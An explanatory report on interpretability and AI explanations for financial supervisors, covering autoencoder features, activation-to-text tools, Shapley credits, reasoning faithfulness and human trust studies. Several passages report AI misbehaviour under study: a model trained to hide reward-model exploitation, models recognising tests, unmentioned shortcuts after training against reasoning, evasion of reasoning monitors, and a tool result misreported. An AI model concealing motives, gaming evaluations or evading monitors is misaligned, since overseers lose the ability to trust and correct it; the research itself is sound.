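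The scan did help the researchers find a mistake. During the 2008 crisis, the model predicted that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. The model's explanation was that frightened investors would buy Treasury bills and push up the rate, but heavy buying raises the price of a bill and lowers its rate. The explanation also left out the central bank. When Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, the model predicted a fall, and its explanation included the central bank's response. When they applied the same strength in every month, the forecasts closely followed the professionals'. But they already knew which forecast was wrong and what it had left out, whereas in a new crisis nobody would know which feature to strengthen.

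Steering can also be more precise than an instruction. The researchers offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. A preference for safety should not affect this choice, and the model kept choosing the $12 million project however much they strengthened a feature for caution. When they instead told it to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually chose the $7 million one. The scan showed that the instruction had also weakened features for capital budgeting. A central bank that simulates nervous depositors by telling a chatbot to be nervous may therefore change other aspects of the depositors' simulated behavior too.

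Readable features did not make predictions worse. Chen and colleagues used about two million Reuters news alerts to predict share prices, once from the model's ordinary activations and once from the labelled features. The resulting trading strategies had a Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, of 3.67 with the ordinary activations and 5.22 with all 7,278 features. A formula with 7,278 terms is too long for a person to understand, but the 50 most predictive features alone gave 3.84.

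### Features that were never there

An impressive result may come from the experiment's design rather than the network. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from their own work in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They trained a network on about 21 years of daily data on large US companies and used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets. The features seemed to do this perfectly, scoring 1.00 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

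However, three of the network's inputs overlapped with the data that defined the three types of market, and the network had received extra training in telling them apart. Neither flaw alone was enough to produce the perfect score. When Roy and colleagues corrected both and tightened the test in other ways, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple statistical model using the raw inputs and 0.364 for features from an untrained network. A few features survived the controls and moved with outside indicators of financial stress that the network had never received.

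Features found in language models have also disappointed researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same AI found different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. An examiner given a list of active features would have reason to ask whether a separately trained autoencoder would produce the same list.

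### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The autoencoder uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations.

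The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers:

score = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average of h over many texts, and E is the average over all cases. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations more accurately from those descriptions.

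Starting with plain copies did not work, because the verbalizer had never received activations as input and so wrote nonsense. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point in the text. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

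The descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

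In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing the calculation supported this. A log that presented 491 as the tool's output would have been wrong, even though the figure itself was correct.

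### An audit for a planted motive

The researchers also tested whether the method helps uncover a motive that a model conceals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

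The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model, used tools and wrote a report. It succeeded if the report identified the common motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the tool they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders pointed to individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not to the motive.

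Most audits therefore still failed. Ten independent attempts at these rates would find the motive at least once in 72 to 80 per cent of cases, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the others. The researchers also knew from earlier work which stage of the network's calculation to examine. When they trained the tool on a later stage, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When auditors could search the documents containing the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the new tool added nothing. A bank that can inspect a model's training data should probably search that data first.

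The same tool can help show whether a model behaves differently under test. On a popular set of programming problems, the descriptions contained signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated in 26 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. No one can observe directly whether these descriptions are right, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test questions more realistic tended to reduce such signs, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate. If a bank's system recognises that it is being validated, the exercise may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

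### Why good reconstruction does not prove a description true

The descriptions often contain invented details. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain them. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

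This is possible because a description scores well if it helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Naming the wrong Korean source still points to Korean history, which helps the reconstructor get close. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones did the most damage on average, but removing false claims related to the topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to test any one claim.

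A tool can also score highly while getting the fact that matters most wrong. Suppose that dependence on a single lender accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, that half of all banks have it, and that the reconstructor handles it separately from everything else. Leaving it out of the descriptions would lower the score by 0.01. Stating the opposite every time would lower it by 0.04, because the error would be twice as large and the score squares errors. A tool that could have scored 0.80 would then score 0.76, which is still near the top of the range the researchers achieved, yet it would mislead the examiner about the most important fact at every bank.

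The two copies could develop a private code, since the score doesn't require ordinary English. In some early runs without the preparatory training, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers tested the finished tools by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

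The verbalizer may also add information that the activations do not contain, because it begins as a copy of a language model and can make inferences. In the audit, the researchers made it from the model under investigation, so its weights already held traces of the invented study. Those traces may help uncover a secret, but they make it harder to tell whether a description reflects what the model was computing at that moment.

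Even an accurate description might concern something that didn't affect the output. To test this, the researchers had Claude complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words to match, and used the reconstructor to adjust the activations accordingly. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so for this rhyme the description had captured something that influenced the output. An examiner could request the same test of a warning, in which someone edits the sentence about the lender and checks whether the probability falls.

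The impossibility theorem concerns training that rewards a model for saying what a human evaluator believes. The training here involves no evaluator, which removes the incentive to tell examiners what they expect, but rewarding reconstruction does not create an incentive to tell the truth.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation the tool needs and the amount of text it produces. Training it for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preparatory stage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token document would produce about five million tokens, more than an examiner could reasonably read. The researchers consider it impractical to process documents much longer than this in full, and examine selected passages instead.

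### What a model can put into words

Some of what a model computes may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe these triggers even though other methods can detect them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is relevant to how much of the computation this is true of. It identifies the representations that a model is ready to express in words at a given point, which the paper calls the J-space.

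These representations hold the intermediate steps of reasoning that the model does not write out. Once "France" is active among them, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic, these representations are smaller in magnitude than others and play no part in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked them, the model still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

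If this holds for financial advice, a description could capture a chain of reasoning about a bank's lenders fairly well, but it might capture much less of a warning that came from recognizing a pattern directly. These representations are also small, which adds to the problem with the reconstruction score, since the score gives most weight to whatever varies most.

The examiner's payment network has never learned any language, so a copy of it could not write a description. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has no language either, but researchers found another way to pass on some of what it had learned.

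### Lessons from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and strong players did not. The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected.

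They then searched for a direction v in the activations that separated the chosen line from the rejected ones. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of a chosen and a rejected line, the task is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line throughout. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps v simple by setting many of its entries to zero. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

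Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should improve its play in the test positions more than training on random positions would. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

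For the novelty filter, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept could pass this filter even if a grandmaster had already thought of it.

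Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the players' results anonymously, as percentages that correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

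| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain was a single puzzle. In one successful case, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance before retreating, because the weakened pawns would later allow a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square and, after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, called its move "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

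The study was too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The puzzles before and after the lesson were different and may have varied in difficulty. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, although the researchers had made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program. Some of the improvement may have come from learning that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves. But the scoring may have understated what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

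A central bank could try something similar with its payment network. It could find a direction that separates flagged banks from others, collect past cases in which that direction was strong, and have examiners study those cases and their outcomes. This would be harder than in chess, where researchers can generate as many positions as they need and check each answer with a strong program. Few banks fail, and the record rarely shows what would have happened if the supervisor had acted differently. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a definition of the concept. An examiner who learned to recognise a dangerous pattern this way might judge banks better but still be unable to write down the reason for an order.

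### From full explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully explain how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was concentrating on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while work on translating activations into text was making progress. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

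Reading internal states is urgent partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Supervisors who read only a system's output and written reasoning may therefore miss more. Anthropic already builds monitors for its working systems on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

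A monitor can be useful even if it is less accurate than an explanation needs to be. If a description suggests that a system has ignored a tool's result, someone can check the records, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. If a central bank cited the same description in an order to a bank, it would be relying on text that might be invented.

For either use, a central bank using a vendor's closed model would have to persuade the vendor to run the tool or provide the activations. The two studies of financial language models avoided this by using Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download and run.

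## Tests of the reasons that AI systems give

Most supervisors never see a system's activations. They receive a list of the inputs that most influenced the decision, a change to the inputs that would have reversed it, or a few sentences of reasons from a language model. Researchers can test all three kinds of explanation by changing the inputs and observing the output, without looking inside the network.

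### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Banks often explain credit models with SHAP, a feature attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20 per cent risk that an applicant will default. Given neither the applicant's income nor their debt, the model would predict 5 per cent. With income alone it would predict 8 per cent, and with debt alone 9 per cent. Income adds 3 points if it is included before debt (from 5 to 8) and 11 points if it is included afterwards (from 9 to 20). Shapley's rule takes the average and credits income with 7 points. Debt adds 4 or 12 points, so it gets 8. The credits add up to 15 points, the whole difference between 5 and 20 per cent.

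With m inputs, the credit for input j is its average contribution over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs given to the model, v(S) is its prediction from them, and the sum covers every set that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. A trained model usually needs a value for every input, so the software fills in the missing ones with values from other borrowers and averages the predictions. Some of the combinations this produces may be very unlike any real applicant.

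For the warning about the mid-sized bank, the method would divide the difference between a typical bank's risk and 90 per cent among the 76 daily figures, showing the examiner which figures to look at. If it attributed much of the difference to something irrelevant, like the ruler beside the skin lesion, the examiner would have good reason to distrust the warning.

But the credits don't show how the inputs interact. The additive model in the table is a second, invented model in which income always adds 7 points and debt always adds 8.

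| | Lender's model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither fact known | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with income only | 8% | 12% |
| Risk with debt only | 9% | 13% |
| Risk with both | 20% | 20% |
| Credit to income | 7 points | 7 points |
| Credit to debt | 8 points | 8 points |

The explanations are identical, although more than half of the increase in the lender's model comes from the combination of this income and this debt. Separately, the income and the debt would add only 3 and 4 points.

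The credits are also assigned only to inputs. If the payment network had inferred that other banks were losing confidence in this one, that latent variable would not appear in the list. Its effect would be spread across the payment and borrowing figures from which the network inferred it, and the examiner would have to guess what those figures had in common.

### What would have changed the decision

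A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, preferably a small one, that would have led to a different output. Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, and that a typical income or debt has the same effect on the prediction as an unknown one. Under the lender's model, the applicant would have got the loan with either a typical income (9 per cent risk) or a typical debt (8 per cent risk). Under the additive model, neither change would have been enough. Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish these two models, which Shapley credits cannot do. Anyone who can run a model can check its counterfactuals.

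Counterfactual explanations describe the model, but not necessarily the world. If a network treats borrowing from the central bank's overnight facility as a sign of trouble, a correct counterfactual might be that its warning about a bank would disappear if the bank stopped borrowing. But if the bank needed the money, stopping would make it less safe, even though the network would rate it as safer.

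### Language models as explainers of credit decisions

Shapley credits are numbers, and a loan officer or customer may prefer sentences. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can explain another model's predictions in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained two credit models on 39,239 loans from the American lender LendingClub, using 24 facts about each loan and its borrower. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the facts by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and the model's weights for logistic regression.

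Three language models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts when the researchers gave them the ranking and told them to copy it. The mistake was writing "2 Months" instead of "2 Years" in the name of a fact. The researchers then gave the models the borrower's details and the predicted risk, and asked them to work out the four most important facts. The table shows the average share of the true top four that each model found, with no examples and with two solved examples.

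| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would find 16.7 per cent of the correct ones on average, so several of these results are worse than chance. Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky, which often differed from what the credit model had used. The answers also changed greatly when the prompt contained two examples, although the credit model and the borrower were the same. Even in the best case, GPT-4-turbo found all four facts for only 13 of the 500 loans.

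A bank would do better to calculate the attribution and use the language model only to put it into words. The copying test doesn't establish that this is safe, because the models returned only a list. A model that reproduces "debt-to-income ratio" correctly could still add a false explanation of why it mattered.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, tested language models that made predictions themselves instead of explaining another program's. It used about 396,000 LendingClub loans, with 21 facts about each. It compared LightGBM, another program based on decision trees, with three small language models that had no training on the loans. Given one repaid loan and one default, LightGBM would rate the repaid loan as safer 73 per cent of the time. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B would do so 67, 65 and 61 per cent of the time, compared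 with 50 per cent for guessing.

AlMarri and colleagues then calculated Shapley credits for 250 loans. The 21 inputs form about two million sets, so they sampled four random orders of the inputs and filled in missing facts from five typical borrowers. This still took about 440 predictions per loan, and a different random sample might give somewhat different credits.

They also asked each language model whether a given fact would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower. Yet Gemma's Shapley credits suggested that high ratios made it more confident of repayment. A loan officer who relied on Gemma's answer would have been wrong about the direction of the effect on its predictions. A weakness of this comparison is that the question was about the fact's effect in general, not about the model's own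 prediction for a particular borrower. Gemma may have given a sound opinion about lending that did not describe how it made its predictions.

Shapley credits can also be hard to defend. LightGBM tended to treat a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, while the language models did the opposite. This may be because the loan's grade already contained most of the information about risk that LightGBM could get from a high rate. If so, the attribution describes the model accurately but is a poor reason to give a customer. Rankings can also mislead when inputs overlap. LightGBM gave more weight to a loan's sub-grade, such as B3, and Gemma to its grade, such as B, though the two carry much the same information.

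### Checking whether the reasons mention what mattered

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show a supervisor how they reached a conclusion. Researchers test whether it does by adding something that changes the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, some of which appealed to the user's opinion or to the model's earlier answers. Over 41,832 runs, it measured how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 per cent. For an examiner,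 the comparable risk is a system that repeats last quarter's verdict on a bank and presents it as a fresh analysis.

Hints in exam questions are artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the idea to decisions about hiring, university admission and loans. For the loan test, a language model read 30 of 2,500 invented applications and suggested facts that might sway a decision. It then wrote pairs of applications that differed in one such fact. The model under test decided on both applications in each pair and gave its reasons.

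Chance could reverse a decision in either direction, so a single reversed pair proves little. The researchers looked for facts that reversed decisions significantly more often one way than the other, and that the model cited in at most 30 per cent of the reversed pairs. They found such facts in all seven models they tested. Five models favoured women applying for loans by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Two versions of Gemma 3 favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

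Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look sensible to an auditor who read it alone.

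To check the method, the researchers planted preferences in a model and told it to hide some and state others openly. The test detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. Its results were also fairly stable across five repeated runs on one model. All five found a preference related to gender, four found one related to English proficiency, and no run contradicted another.

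The test can miss facts that nobody thinks to vary, and changing a name or sentence may alter more than the researchers intended. An unmentioned fact may also be a legitimate reason. A fact may have had an influence even if the test finds nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned preferences partly because it mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. But the method needs no access to activations, so a central bank could use it on a vendor's system by submitting pairs of bank files that differ only in, say, the auditor's name.

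A supervisor can also ask the model to propose the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit an input so that their own decision would change, and then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. One way of prompting produced smaller edits that looked more like a person's choices, but these changed the decision less often, so how convincing an example looked did not show how well the model had identified what it relied on.

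### How training can make written reasoning less informative

Developers might try to improve a model's reasons by rewarding good ones and penalising bad ones. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does not work.

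The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was a small run that did not feed into any released model.

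A bank could repeat the mistake by fine-tuning an AI loan adviser and marking down every explanation that mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The adviser may stop using the neighbourhood, or it may only stop mentioning it. The explanations would look the same either way, so the bank could find out which had happened only by testing the adviser on applications with the neighbourhood changed.

Accidentally grading a model's written reasoning during training does not always do visible harm. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training, and presented evidence that it was still useful for monitoring. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang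 and colleagues had warned that written reasoning, though it helps to detect misbehaviour, may become less useful if training changes. Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model of that name can often evade such monitors when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

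### What imperfect reasons are good for

A model's reasons can omit something important and still reveal a good deal about how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests with hints only work on models that follow the hints, which fewer and fewer do. It proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

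They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. One of 18 language models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

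If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of the possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that such explanations help human observers too.

A sensible explanation might help an observer no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, using only replacement models that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's explanations thus seem to contain some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could also supply.

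Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve and kill the men. The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on diagnosing diabetes. The models had no obvious motive to mislead in these settings. Mayne and colleagues warn that a good average may not be enough where a single failure is serious.

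Even a wrong explanation can be useful if it exposes an error. One language model's explanation for its forecast included the claim that heavy buying of Treasury bills would raise their interest rate. Any economist could spot that mistake, whether or not the reasoning had produced the forecast, but could not have found it from the forecast alone.

Suppose the examiner's system adds to its warning that the risk is 90 per cent because three lenders have stopped renewing their overnight loans. The examiner can check this with the lenders, and can also run the system again with those loans restored to see whether the figure changes. If the lenders have withdrawn but the figure hardly changes, the withdrawal is still worth acting on. The central bank could cite it in an order, but only to justify as much concern as the loss of three lenders warrants, which may be far less than a 90 per cent risk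 would warrant.

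## Experiments with people who receive explanations

An explanation can give an examiner something to check, such as a claim that three lenders have withdrawn, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. To find out which happens, researchers give people the same advice with and without an explanation and compare their decisions. They have to do this separately for right and wrong advice, because anything that makes people agree with an AI more often will look helpful in a test where the AI is mostly right.

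### More trust in good advice and bad

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 real clinical cases each. The students estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses, received advice from GPT-4 and estimated again. The advice was right 73.4 per cent of the time. Some students, chosen at random, also received the reasons for it. The reasons raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

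If p is the share of advice that is right, the overall effect in percentage points is

net gain = p × 4.3 − (1 − p) × 4.6

At p = 0.734 this comes to 1.9 points. (The paper gives 3.2, which appears to leave out the losses.) If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do net harm once less than about 52 per cent of the advice was right. Even at 73.4 per cent accuracy, the losses outweigh the gains if following wrong advice does more than about 2.6 times as much damage as ignoring right advice. This may well be the case for an examiner whose intervention could start a run.

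Explanations had the largest effects on students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand, raising their accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowering it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. Students also underestimated by 23 per cent how much explained advice would sway them. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, which would help only if its confidence reliably indicates whether it is right.

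People without professional training behaved similarly. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to judge from a short profile either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters of the groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct, so a lack of feedback cannot explain these results.

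*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The study suggested that an AI that explains its recommendations may lead to worse decisions than one that only makes recommendations.

### Wrong data and wrong logic

Whether an explanation exposes a mistake may depend on the kind of mistake. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published an experiment on this by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being the applicant in five invented credit applications, and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Participants earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful rejections that the researchers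 had planted:

- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts, and so overlooked an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using just 11 per cent of their available credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not describe how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the first group and, for each other group, the difference from the first in percentage points.

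| | All available data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the decision based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the decision based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the decision that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average score on all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
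| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were more often able to name its most important factor. They also felt more confident, but they caught fewer of its errors in logic. Predicting what a system will do is therefore different from recognizing when it is wrong.

Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic, but not whether the logic was sound. The effect of adding the exact rule fits this idea. The wrong data were also the only error participants could confirm directly, by comparing the explanation with the applicant's profile. An examiner might likewise confirm that a bank had borrowed from the central bank's overnight facility and accept the warning without asking whether such borrowing is a sign of trouble.

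The experiment used only one case for each type of error, so some of the differences may come from the particular applicants. It also had no group that received no explanation, so the results show that the list of available data worked better than the other explanations, but not that it worked better than no explanation.

### Explanations that contradict what people believe

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in six job centres of a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors used a model that predicted whether a newly unemployed person would still be out of work a year later. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors with the largest Shapley credits.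 All the counsellors could replace the model's rating with their own.

The model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk. The researchers inferred that the counsellors believed the opposite, because the control group often lowered the model's risk rating for graduates. A counsellor could easily mistake education's Shapley value for a claim that education makes it harder to find a job, and reject the prediction along with the claim.

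The researchers analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk and compared the counsellors' final ratings with what later happened. Seeing the explanation lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when education was not among the listed factors, and by a further 10.4 points when it was. Most of that further loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. For graduates in the control group, overrides were about 16 points less accurate than accepted ratings, after adjusting for the risk score. The gap was about 28 points among counsellors who saw education on the list. Wan and colleagues think that education, as a surprising factor, drew attention away from everything else the counsellors knew about the case.

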